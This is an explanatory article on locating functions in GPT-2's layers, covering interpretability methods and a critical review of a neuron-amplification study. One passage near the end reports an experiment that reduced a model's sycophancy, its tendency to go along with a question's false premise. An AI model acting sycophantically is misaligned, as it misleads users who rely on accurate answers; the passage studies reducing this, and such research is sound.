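# Which layers of GPT-2 handle arithmetic, logic, grammar and meaning

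## What are GPT-2's layers, and how do researchers attribute a job to one of them?

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained all four models solely to predict the next token in about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. The models had no separate training in arithmetic, logic or grammar, so any ability they have in those areas comes from learning to predict web text.

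GPT-2 turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest model and 48 in the largest. The layers of one model share a design and differ only in their weights, the numbers set during training. Training may have divided the work among them, with arithmetic at one depth and meaning at another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output from its internal parts, have proposed many such divisions. For example, *Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) places arithmetic at layer 8 and logic at layer 10 of the second-smallest GPT-2. How much such a claim means depends on the method behind it.

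### The four models

| Model | Layers | Number of last layer | Width | Attention heads per layer | MLP neurons per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 23 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 | 1,280 | 20 | 5,120 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 47 | 1,600 | 25 | 6,400 | 1,558 million |

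Width is the length of the vector the model keeps for each token. Each layer contains attention heads and MLP neurons, both explained in the walkthrough of a prompt below. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of a 24-layer model is layer 23.

Radford and colleagues give the layers and widths, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) gives the head counts. The width divided by the number of heads is 64 in every size, so the larger models have more heads of the same size. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports 3,072 neurons in Small and 4,096 in Medium, which is four times the width in both. The figures for Large and XL are calculated from the same ratio, which is also the default in *HookedTransformerConfig*, the settings page of TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models.

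Radford and colleagues gave the models' parameter counts as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million, but OpenAI later wrote in the notes to its code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The table has the corrected figures from OpenAI's six-month follow-up to the release. Many papers, including the one by Akhtar and colleagues, still use the old figures, and the "345M" GPT-2 in those papers is GPT-2 Medium.

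Researchers still study GPT-2 in 2026 because it is small enough to run on consumer hardware and OpenAI published its weights, which Hugging Face's *gpt2* page offers under the permissive MIT licence. It is also thoroughly documented. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six public releases of sparse autoencoders (tools that break a model's activations into more interpretable pieces) for the smallest model alone.

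### One prompt, from text to prediction

GPT-2 Medium's tokeniser first splits the prompt "47 + 83 =" into four tokens: "47", " +", " 83" and " =", where the leading space is part of the token. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent strings have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. This affects numbers more than words. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) point out in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that the year 1700 is one token, but 1732 is split into two, "17" and "32".

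Next, the model looks up each token in a large table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. It then adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. The four resulting vectors, one per token, are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that passes through the stack.

Then the layers act, one after another. Each has two parts, a block of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for layer $l$ at one token position as

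$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$. Layer numbers start at 0, so the embeddings are $h^{(-1)}$ and layer 0 turns them into $h^{(0)}$. (Meng and colleagues start at 1, so in their notation the embeddings are $h^{(0)}$.) The plus signs in the formula mean that each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the last layer's output is the sum of the embedding and every correction.

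The attention part moves information between positions. Each head assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every pair of a current position $i$ and an earlier or identical position $j$, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_{OV} \, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after a rescaling step. In the terms of Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, one pair of learned matrices (query and key) determines where the head attends, and the combined matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes into the stream. The condition $j \le i$ means that no position receives anything from a later one. At the " =" position, then, a head with a large weight on " 83" copies something about that number forward.

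The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}^{(l)} = W_{proj} \, \sigma\big(W_{fc} \, \gamma(h^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)})\big)$$

First, $\gamma$ rescales the vector and $W_{fc}$ expands it from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. Then the nonlinear function $\sigma$ pushes most negative values close to zero, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to 1,024 numbers. The 4,096 numbers in the middle are the neurons. In any layer, the MLP at " =" has access only to the vector at that position, so it cannot combine 47 with 83 until attention heads in the same layer or an earlier one have brought both numbers there.

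After layer 23 the model rescales the vector at " =" once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix $W_U$. GPT-2 reuses the embedding matrix for this, turned on its side. Out come 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The correct continuation is " 130", and the probability it receives here, before anyone tampers with the model, is the baseline probability. GPT-2 produces a prediction at every position, including one for what follows "47", but only the prediction at " =" bears on the sum.

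### Relative depth

Layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium and layer 8 of GPT-2 Small share a number and little else, because one sits in a stack twice as tall as the other. To compare models of different sizes, divide the layer's number by the number of the last layer:

$$\text{relative depth} = \frac{l}{L-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The first layer gets 0 and the last gets 1. Layer 8 of Medium is at 8/23 = 0.35, about a third of the way up. Layer 8 of Small is at 8/11 = 0.73, well into the upper half. The closest counterpart in Small to Medium's layer 8 is layer 4, at 4/11 = 0.36.

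Relative depth puts two models on a common scale, but only experiments can show whether they do the same work at the same relative depth.

### What "layer 8 does arithmetic" can mean

People use the sentence for at least four different claims, and a layer can satisfy one while failing the others.

The weakest claim about a layer is that it is *readable*, meaning researchers can recover something relevant to the sum, such as one of the numbers or the answer, from the model's activations there. A layer can be readable even if the model never uses that information.

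A layer is *necessary* if removing or disrupting its contribution makes the model get the sum wrong or give the right answer less probability.

A layer is *improvable* if some change to it makes the right answer more probable. An improvable layer may still be unnecessary, if the model does well without it, and a necessary layer may already work so well that no change would help.

Finally, a layer is *selective* if it matters for arithmetic and little else. Most readers will take "the arithmetic layer" to mean a layer of this kind. Researchers can find the layer where an intervention has the largest effect on sums by testing each layer on sums alone. To show that the layer is selective, they must also repeat the intervention there on other tasks, such as grammar, facts and rhymes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines selectivity, under the name "specificity", in circuits, which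 are small sets of components that reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task.

None of the four describes the calculation. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, and add that "it does not consider what computations they perform". They also define a behaviour partly by the choice of prompts, so "arithmetic" in a given experiment means whatever sums the researchers used.

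The methods fall into two groups, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls observational and interventional. Observational methods examine activations, without changing them, to find what information they hold. Interventional methods change an activation and measure the effect on the output.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself alone. Suppose the question is where GPT-2 represents whether a sum carries a ten, as 47 + 83 does because 7 + 3 makes 10. The procedure would run as follows:

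1. Write a few thousand sums and label each one "carries" or "does not carry".
2. Run the model on each sum and save the residual stream at the " =" position after every layer.
3. For each layer, train a classifier to predict the label from the saved vector, using only part of the sums.
4. Test each classifier on the sums it has not met.

The simplest classifier is linear, $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h^{(l)} + b)$, where training sets $W$ and $b$. The measured quantity is accuracy on the $n$ held-out sums, minus what a classifier would score by always giving the commoner label:

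$$\text{gain}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_k = y_k] - \text{acc}_{\text{guess}}$$

A plot of the gain against $l$ shows at which depths the property is easy to extract. A high gain supports the claim that the layer is readable but not the other three claims, because the researcher supplies the classifier and the model may not use the information the classifier finds.

### The logit lens

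The logit lens needs no training. It comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT*, which starts from the observation that the output matrix can multiply any vector of the right length, whether or not the vector comes from the last layer. So take the residual stream after layer $l$, skip all the remaining layers, and apply the final steps at once:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \gamma(h^{(l)})\big)$$

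The result is a full set of next-token probabilities for every layer, as if the model ended there. According to the post, these early readings can make sense because each layer only adds to the stream, so there is little reason for the meaning of the stream's coordinates to change from one layer to the next.

There are several ways to turn the readings into a number. One can follow the probability of the correct token from layer to layer, or its rank among all 50,257. The post itself prefers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the early distribution is from the final one and is zero when they agree:

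$$D_{KL}(p^{\text{final}} \,\|\, p^{(l)}) = \sum_t p^{\text{final}}(t) \log \frac{p^{\text{final}}(t)}{p^{(l)}(t)}$$

Researchers also apply the lens to single components, a method called direct logit attribution. Hanna and colleagues multiply one attention head's output by the output matrix to find which tokens that head makes more likely. For a component with output $a$, the direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is the dot product $W_U[t] \cdot a$, up to the final rescaling.

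Like a probe, the lens supports the claim that a layer is readable, but it detects only what is already in the form of a next-token prediction. A probe can detect any property for which the researcher has labels, in whatever form the model stores it, so it might detect an intermediate result such as "there is a carry" that the lens misses.

### What interventions measure

Every interventional method needs a score for the model's answer before and after the change. Call it $M$. The obvious choice is the probability of the correct token. Another is that probability's logarithm. Much of the work on circuits uses the logit difference instead:

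$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the running example, the logit difference could be the logit of " 130" minus the logit of " 99". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this score the most. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and adding a vector changes logits by a roughly fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. Raising the correct token's logit by 2, for example, takes its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 30% to about 76%. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to put a number after an equals sign.

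Some tasks have more than one right answer. For sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is acceptable, Hanna and colleagues add up the probability of all the valid two-digit endings and subtract that of the invalid ones:

$$M = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year. This score runs from −1 to 1.

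For any choice of $M$, the effect of an intervention is the score after it minus the score before it, usually averaged over many prompts.

### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure what the model loses. In zero ablation, they replace the output of a chosen head, MLP or neuron with zeros while the model processes a prompt. Later computations then use the altered stream. Zeroing both parts of a layer reduces the update formula to $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)}$, so the vector passes through unchanged.

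Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average $\bar{a}$ over a set of reference prompts:

$$\Delta_{\text{abl}} = M(x;\, a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - M(x)$$

The notation $a \leftarrow \bar{a}$ means "run prompt $x$ with $\bar{a}$ in place of $a$". A large negative value is evidence that the component is necessary for this task. A positive value means the component was pushing the model away from the right answer.

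Because the ablation averages over the reference prompts, it removes information that varies among them and keeps what they share. If they are all sums of the form "a + b =", the average keeps the information that the prompt is a sum and a number should follow, but loses which numbers are being added. If they are random web pages, the average loses both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues studied sentences about two named people, so they averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar constant and removed the information that identifies the right name.

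### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one the same component produced on a different prompt. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), which is about the method's limits, calls it a central tool of the field, and it also goes by the names interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. For a model that gets both sums right, an experiment might go like this:

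1. Choose a clean prompt $x$, "47 + 83 =", and a contrasting prompt $x'$ with the same number of tokens, "47 + 52 =", whose answer is 99.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the MLP output of layer 8 at the " =" position, insert the activation from the contrasting run.
4. Record how far the score moves from 130 towards 99.
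5. Repeat for every layer, and if need be for every position and head.

The measured effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = M(x;\, a \leftarrow a(x')) - M(x)$$

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction "noising" because it puts the wrong information into a good run. A large drop supports the claim that the component is necessary, and does so more precisely than ablation does. The two prompts differ only in the second number, so the drop reflects the effect of that number and not of anything the prompts share. Comparing "83 + 47 =" with "83 - 47 =" would instead pick out components that respond to the operation.

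The opposite direction, denoising, runs the contrasting prompt and inserts a clean activation to find out whether the original answer comes back. A convenient measure is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes, 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery:

$$R = \frac{M(x';\, a \leftarrow a(x)) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

Meng and colleagues use a version that needs no second prompt. They make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name a fact's subject, such as "The Space Needle". The total effect is $P - P_*$, where $P$ and $P_*$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the clean and corrupted runs. The indirect effect of a hidden state is $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h} - P_*$, where $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}$ is the probability of the correct answer when they restore only that state in the corrupted run.

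When denoising succeeds, it shows that the inserted activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. This is stronger than showing that the information is "readable", because later layers must have acted on the activation. It does not show that the component is necessary, since another might have worked as well. Denoising therefore does not fit neatly under any of the four claims.

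Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap with two toy circuits in which components A and B feed into C. If C works only when both A *and* B are right, corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising finds all three components, but restoring A alone achieves nothing while B is still wrong. If C works when either A *or* B is right, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one does no harm because the other is still right. A transformer can contain both arrangements, so two experiments on the same model and task can produce different lists of important layers even if both are done correctly.

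In a plot of results by layer, a peak at layer 8 also means different things depending on what the researcher patched. The MLP output of layer 8 is what that layer's MLP adds, while the residual stream after layer 8 is the sum of the embedding and everything that layers 0 to 8 have added.

### Path patching

A patched activation normally affects every later component that receives it. Path patching confines the change to one route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream as in GPT-2:

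$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times on the right-hand side, once for each route from input to output. Give each appearance its own label:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four labels stand for the same prompt, the model's answer is unchanged. A researcher can then set $x_3$ to the contrasting prompt and leave the other three at the clean one. Now $f_1$ receives the output $f_0$ computes from the contrasting prompt, while the version of $f_0$'s output that goes straight to the final output still comes from the clean prompt. Any change in the answer must come through the connection from $f_0$ to $f_1$.

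In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues use this method to separate the direct effect of layer 10's MLP on the logits from its effect through layer 11. Their contrasting prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, so "1732" becomes "1701". They run the altered input through layer 10's MLP and send the result only to the logits, while layer 11's attention and MLP still receive the original version. The effect is again $M$ with the route altered minus $M$ without. Researchers choose what counts as a direct route. Wang and colleagues, who were interested in attention heads, let direct routes run through MLPs, while Hanna and colleagues count a route through any later MLP as indirect.

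With a large drop, path patching supports the claim that a particular connection is necessary. It can also test a whole circuit at once. The researcher lists the routes that supposedly matter, feeds the clean prompt through those and the contrasting prompt through all the rest, and checks how much of the original behaviour survives. Let $G_H(x, x')$ be the output of this mixed run and $\text{dist}$ any measure of distance between two outputs. In this notation, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many pairs of prompts, the two quantities that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define are

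$$\text{unexplained effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(G(x),\, G_H(x, x'))\big]$$

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{unexplained effect}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(G(x),\, G(x'))\big]}\right) \times 100\%$$

The denominator is the damage from switching every route to the contrasting prompt. The proportion is 100% if the listed routes account for everything. It can fall below zero when the mixed run is further from the original than a run on the contrasting prompt would be.

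### Amplification

The methods so far remove or swap information. Amplification turns up what is already there, and it is the method behind the assignment of arithmetic to layer 8 and logic to layer 10. Akhtar and colleagues first choose the neurons. They run the model on task prompts, such as sums, and on neutral descriptive sentences, and for each neuron $j$ they compute the difference between its average activation $n_j$ on the two sets:

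$$d_j = \overline{n_j}^{\,\text{task}} - \overline{n_j}^{\,\text{neutral}}$$

The neurons with the largest positive differences in a layer become the candidates. During a single forward pass the researchers multiply the outputs of those neurons by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1. The weights stay as they were, and once the pass is over the model behaves as before. In terms of the MLP formula, the intervention adds

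$$\sum_{j \in \text{selected}} (\alpha - 1)\, n_j \, w_j$$

to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is the column of $W_{proj}$ that belongs to neuron $j$. All later layers then work from the altered stream.

For the effect, Akhtar and colleagues use the relative change in the probability of the correct token:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

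A 20% improvement can be a rise from 0.010 to 0.012 or from 0.50 to 0.60. A positive result supports the claim that the layer is improvable for that task. Researchers would need an ablation or a noising patch to show that the layer is necessary, and they would need to try the same amplification on other tasks to show that it is selective.

### Gradient-based scores

Exact patching takes one run of the model for each component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a full sweep at one token position takes a manageable 156 runs per pair of prompts. GPT-2 Medium has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 MLP neurons, and patching those one by one on hundreds of prompts would take far more computation.

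Attribution patching replaces the sweep with an estimate from calculus. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ records how fast the score changes for a tiny change in the activation $a$. Multiply it by the change that a patch would make, and the product approximates the effect of the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets the true effect beside the estimate, with $\delta = a(x') - a(x)$ for the difference between the two prompts' activations:

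$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

*AtP* (2024) describes this as a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the score as changing linearly between the two activations. The method is attractive because it needs little compute. Two forward passes compute the activations for both prompts and one backward pass computes every gradient, so three passes are enough to score all 98,304 neurons.

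The straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the score curves, and several refinements address this. Integrated gradients, which *SAGE* (2024) describes, use gradients from several points between the two activations instead of one. Relevance patching still multiplies the activation difference by the gradient, but it changes the rules for computing the gradient in the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives those rules. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which uses GPT-2 as a test case, corrects the estimates by checking them against a small number of real patches.

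A gradient score provisionally supports the same claim as the corresponding patch. When it starts from clean activations, as in the formula above, it estimates the effect of noising, so a large negative score suggests that the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations to speed up the search in large models.

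## What did the experiment that assigned arithmetic to layer 8 and logic to layer 10 find?

Akhtar and colleagues found that turning up a few MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium can make the right next token somewhat more probable. The layer where this worked best seemed to depend on the subject: layer 8 for arithmetic, layer 10 for logic, layer 21 for poetry and sentiment, and layer 22 for code. Both versions of the study, released in April and May 2026, include these layer assignments. Only the April version has a table of the best layer for each task, and that table matches the assignments for just four of the twelve tasks.

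The experiment was meant to show when amplification is worth trying, and Akhtar and colleagues call the layer map "a secondary finding" that emerged from the results. A pattern that researchers notice after running thousands of settings needs more checking than one they predicted.

### How the search worked

The twelve tasks cover mathematics, poetry, code completion and logical reasoning, each at an easy, medium and hard level. The second version has one example per domain: the sum 847 + 293, a verse that begins "Below the moon's glow", the opening of a function for Fibonacci numbers, and a syllogism about Socrates the philosopher. The score is always the probability of a target token. That suits a sum, which has one right answer (though a number like 1,140 may take more than one token). For a verse, the score depends on which continuation the researchers counted as correct, and they do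 not explain in the second version how they chose it.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the neurons by contrasting task text with neutral text, which picks up anything that distinguishes the two. Sums contain digits and operators, so a neuron that fires on any digit can be selected as easily as one that helps with addition. The researchers describe the layer 10 neurons as responding to words such as "if", "then" and "therefore", but a neuron that only detects these words would do the same.

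They then tried every combination of 24 layers, 7 neuron counts (3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and 12 multipliers between 1.1 and 2.4:

$$24 \times 7 \times 12 = 2{,}016 \text{ settings per task}, \qquad 2{,}016 \times 12 \text{ tasks} = 24{,}192 \text{ experiments}$$

Trying every layer was a good choice because it kept the researchers' expectations out of the search. The abstract presents the 24,192 experiments as covering both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, but the calculation uses 24 layers throughout, so Medium alone accounts for the total.

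It is unclear what the researchers scaled. They write that each MLP in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, which is right, and that they placed a hook (a piece of code that intercepts activations) at the "feed-forward output" in TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the hook at an MLP's output exposes a vector as wide as the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium that is 1,024 numbers, and by that point the matrix $W_{proj}$ has already mixed the 4,096 neurons together. Leaving out a constant term, each of the 1,024 numbers is a weighted sum over all the neurons:

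$$m_k = \sum_{j=1}^{4096} W_{proj}[k,j]\; n_j$$

If the researchers used this hook, their "15 arithmetic neurons" were 15 of these sums, and every neuron in the layer contributed to each one. The comparison between layers could still hold, because the procedure was the same at every layer, but there would be much less evidence that neurons specialise in arithmetic or logic.

### The main result: low baselines gain most

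Five of the twelve tasks (all three levels of mathematics, plus medium and hard poetry) had a baseline probability below 0.07. Akhtar and colleagues call this range Zone 1 and report a mean improvement of 27.85% there, with a peak of 70.3%. The other seven tasks had baselines above 0.10 (Zone 3) and gained less than 8%. No tasks fell in Zone 2, the range in between. Across the twelve tasks, the rank correlation between baseline and improvement is −0.762 (p = 0.004), with a 95% interval from −0.918 to −0.351. The linear correlation is weaker, at −0.503, and is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.095).

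The 27.85% gain is the average of the best results on the five tasks, each the maximum over 2,016 settings, so it doesn't show the gain from a typical setting. One of the poetry tasks gained 70.3%, and the other four tasks average about 17%.

The boundary at 0.07 also came from the data. In the first version, Akhtar and colleagues explain that they started with 0.05 and raised it to 0.07 because medium poetry (0.066) and hard poetry (0.063) behaved like the low-baseline tasks. They advise against reading much into the exact number. Because the twelve tasks helped define the zones, they cannot also serve as an independent test of them.

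Part of the negative correlation is built into the score. Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds of the right token by a factor $r$, whatever the task. From a baseline $p$, the relative improvement is then

$$\frac{p' - p}{p} = \frac{(r-1)(1-p)}{1 + (r-1)\,p}$$

With $r = 1.3$, a token's probability rises by about 30% of its starting value if it starts at 0.01, but by only 13% if it starts at 0.50, even though the intervention multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Zone 3 tasks gained even less than the formula predicts.

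The tasks also make it hard to separate the effect of baseline from that of subject. All the mathematics is in Zone 1, and all the code and logic is in Zone 3. Only poetry has tasks in both, so the claim that baseline matters more than task type depends heavily on three poetry prompts or sets of prompts. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless attribute 58% of the variation to baseline, 28% to how localised the circuit is, and 14% to task type. The first figure is the square of the rank correlation. They show no calculation for the other two and call all three "working approximations". The percentages add up to exactly 100, so none of the variation is attributed to chance or to the choice of prompts.

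### The layer map and the reasons for it

Akhtar and colleagues give a reason for each of the four assignments:

| Layer | Relative depth | Assigned work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | Arithmetic | Neurons respond strongly to numerical text, and amplifying them does almost nothing for poetry or code |
| 10 | 0.43 | Logic | Neurons respond to words that signal an inference |
| 21 | 0.91 | Abstract meaning | Neurons respond to the whole sentence, and poetry and sentiment both depend on tone and figurative meaning |
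| 22 | 0.96 | Code syntax | Code completion is surface pattern matching, and token-level patterns are clearest near the output |

The researchers also argue that GPT-2 has some arithmetic ability, despite baselines near zero. Without it, they say, amplification would produce erratic results, but the gains in mathematics were unusually consistent. They infer that the circuits exist but contribute too little. This argument is sensible if the gains depend on the particular numbers in each sum. It is weaker if amplification just makes every number more probable after an equals sign or a question about a sum, since that would also produce consistent gains. The probability of the correct token alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing it with the probability of wrong numbers could.

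The reason given for placing abstract meaning at layer 21 is that it is abstract, while the reason given for placing code syntax at layer 22 is that it is superficial. These reasons fit together awkwardly. They could probably have been used to explain the reverse order too, so they add little support to the map of layers.

### The table of best layers

In the second version, Akhtar and colleagues write that mathematics peaked at layer 8 at all three levels and that difficulty did not move the best layer within any domain. The table in the first version gives the layer of the most successful setting for each task:

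| Domain | Layer in the map | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Logic | 10 | 0 | 22 | 10 |
| Poetry | 21 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| Code | 22 | 22 | 14 | 15 |

The best layer changes with difficulty in every domain. In mathematics, it moves from layer 8 to nearly the top of the model, then to the bottom. Only one task per domain matches the map: easy mathematics, hard logic, hard poetry and easy code. Layer 22, which supposedly handles code syntax, is the best layer for one task each in mathematics, logic and code. For poetry, layer 14 is best for two tasks and layer 21 for one, although according to the second version, layer 21 comes up most often.

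In this table, knowing a task's domain, such as mathematics, does not help predict which layer is best to amplify. If each domain had its own layer, two tasks from the same domain should share a best layer more often than two tasks from different domains. Only one of the 12 same-domain pairs does (easy and medium poetry, about 8%), compared with six of the 54 cross-domain pairs (about 11%). Best layers are also no closer together within a domain. They are 9.8 layers apart on average for two tasks in the same domain, against 8.9 for two tasks in different domains.

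Seven of the 66 pairs of tasks share a best layer, whereas about three would if each task's best layer were picked at random from the 24. All seven matches are at layers 0, 14 or 22. Some layers may respond more to amplification than others, whatever the prompt is about, but twelve tasks are too few to be sure.

Akhtar and colleagues address the mismatch in the second version, where they state that the peaks in the map are averages over all neuron counts and multipliers, not the results of single best settings. This could well make a difference, because each layer has 7 × 12 = 84 settings per task. For example, layer 8 might raise the answer to a medium sum by a steady 8% in all of them, while layer 22 raises it by 13% at one setting and does harm at most of the others. Layer 22 would then rank first in the table, and layer 8 would rank first in the map. The average would also be the better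 guide, because one lucky setting has little effect on it.

If the averages put all three levels of mathematics at layer 8, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Three tasks that each picked one of 24 layers at random would agree only once in 576 times, and agreement in all four domains would be far less likely. The averages would therefore be the most important evidence in the study, but neither version includes the 24 numbers a reader would need for each task. The second version refers readers to the first for full experimental logs, but the first has only the best settings.

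The second version gives two averages, 6.8% for logic at layer 10 and 3.2% for code at layer 22. Neither can show a peak without the same figure for the other 23 layers. It is also unclear which results were averaged. The best gains in Zone 3 are below 8%, and an average over 84 settings, some with multipliers as mild as 1.1, should be well below the best. The 6.8% figure looks more like the average of three best results, as 27.85% was for Zone 1.

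The first version also contains a warning that the layer assignments were "not perfectly stable across every run". Akhtar and colleagues dropped both the table and the warning from the second version, so someone who reads only that version would not know that hard sums had responded best at layer 0.

### How large the gains are

The improvements are relative to the baseline, so a large percentage can be a small change in probability. On easy mathematics, the model's probability for the target token rises from 0.0256 to about 0.033 at the best setting, a gain of 29%. On hard mathematics, it rises from 0.0032 to 0.0037, or about 16%. The largest gain in the main search, 70.3% on a poetry task, is a rise from roughly 0.065 to 0.11.

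None of these changes necessarily alters the model's most probable answer. A token with a probability of 0.033 leaves almost 97% of the probability to other tokens, and the study does not report how many sums the model got right before and after amplification. The mathematics results therefore support a modest version of the claim that a layer can be improved, but they do not show that amplification makes GPT-2 answer more sums correctly.

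The choice of scale even affects which domain gained most. An average gain of 3.2% on code, where baselines run from 0.32 to 0.51, is a rise of 0.010 to 0.016 in probability. That is more than the 0.007 for easy mathematics. On the log-odds scale the order flips back:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Easy mathematics changes by about 0.26 in log-odds, and code by 0.05 to 0.07. Log-odds are the fairer measure here, for the same reason that researchers prefer logit differences when they patch activations. Mathematics therefore probably responded more than code, as Akhtar and colleagues say. The comparison still slightly favors mathematics, because its figure is a best result and the figure for code is described as an average.

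### Choosing the best of 2,016 settings

The search has no randomness inside the model. The same prompt with the same setting always gives the same probability. Luck comes in through the prompts, because a setting may happen to help the particular sums in the experiment and do nothing for other sums. Write the measured gain for setting $s$ as

$$g_s = \mu_s + e_s$$

where $\mu_s$ is the gain over all sums of that kind and $e_s$ is the accident of the chosen prompts. Taking the largest $g_s$ favours settings with a large $e_s$, so the winner's gain is usually an overestimate.

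Suppose that no setting has any real effect and that accidental gains and losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 2,016 independent settings would then show a gain of about 17%. The real settings are far from independent, since scaling the same ten neurons by 1.5 or by 1.6 gives nearly the same output. If they amounted to only 24 independent tries, one per layer, the best would still show a gain of about 10%. These figures don't estimate the bias in the study, because the true size of the accidental gains and losses is unknown, but they do show that a best gain of 15% could come from settings with no general effect.

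Chance also affects the choice of layer. If several layers respond about equally well to sums, a new set of sums may change which one ranks first. This could be why the best layer for mathematics changes from 8 to 22 to 0.

Luck would affect an average over 500 sums far less than the result of a single sum, but neither version gives the number of prompts for any of the twelve tasks. The second version defines two scores that would also have helped in judging the role of luck, the share of settings that produce any improvement and the number that produce more than 10%, but it reports no values for either.

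The usual safeguard is to choose the setting on one group of prompts and measure its effect on another. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model than GPT-2. The researchers doubled the activations of ten neurons connected with sycophancy, here the tendency to go along with a question's false premise. On the 16 prompts they had used to pick the neurons, the model corrected the premise 88% of the time, up from 56%. On 50 new prompts of the same kind, the rate rose from 44% to 72%. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, the gain was 14 points. The gain persisted on new prompts, but it shrank from 32 points to 28 and then 14 as the prompts became less like those used to pick the neurons. Akhtar and colleagues describe no such split for their twelve tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 29% for easy mathematics would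 remain on new sums.

The study also lacks a control with randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether the arithmetic neurons in layer 8 matter or whether any 15 neurons there would have worked as well. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the weights of language models and found that many of the changes improved one task while harming others. An effect confined to one task can therefore come from a change that wasn't aimed at that task. However, this was common only in large models. Helpful random changes were rare in small ones, and even the smallest model they compared, at 0.5 billion parameters, is bigger than GPT-2 Medium. Gan and Isola also measured whether models solved problems, which is a much harder test than whether one token's probability goes up a little, since almost any change to a model will move that probability up or down.

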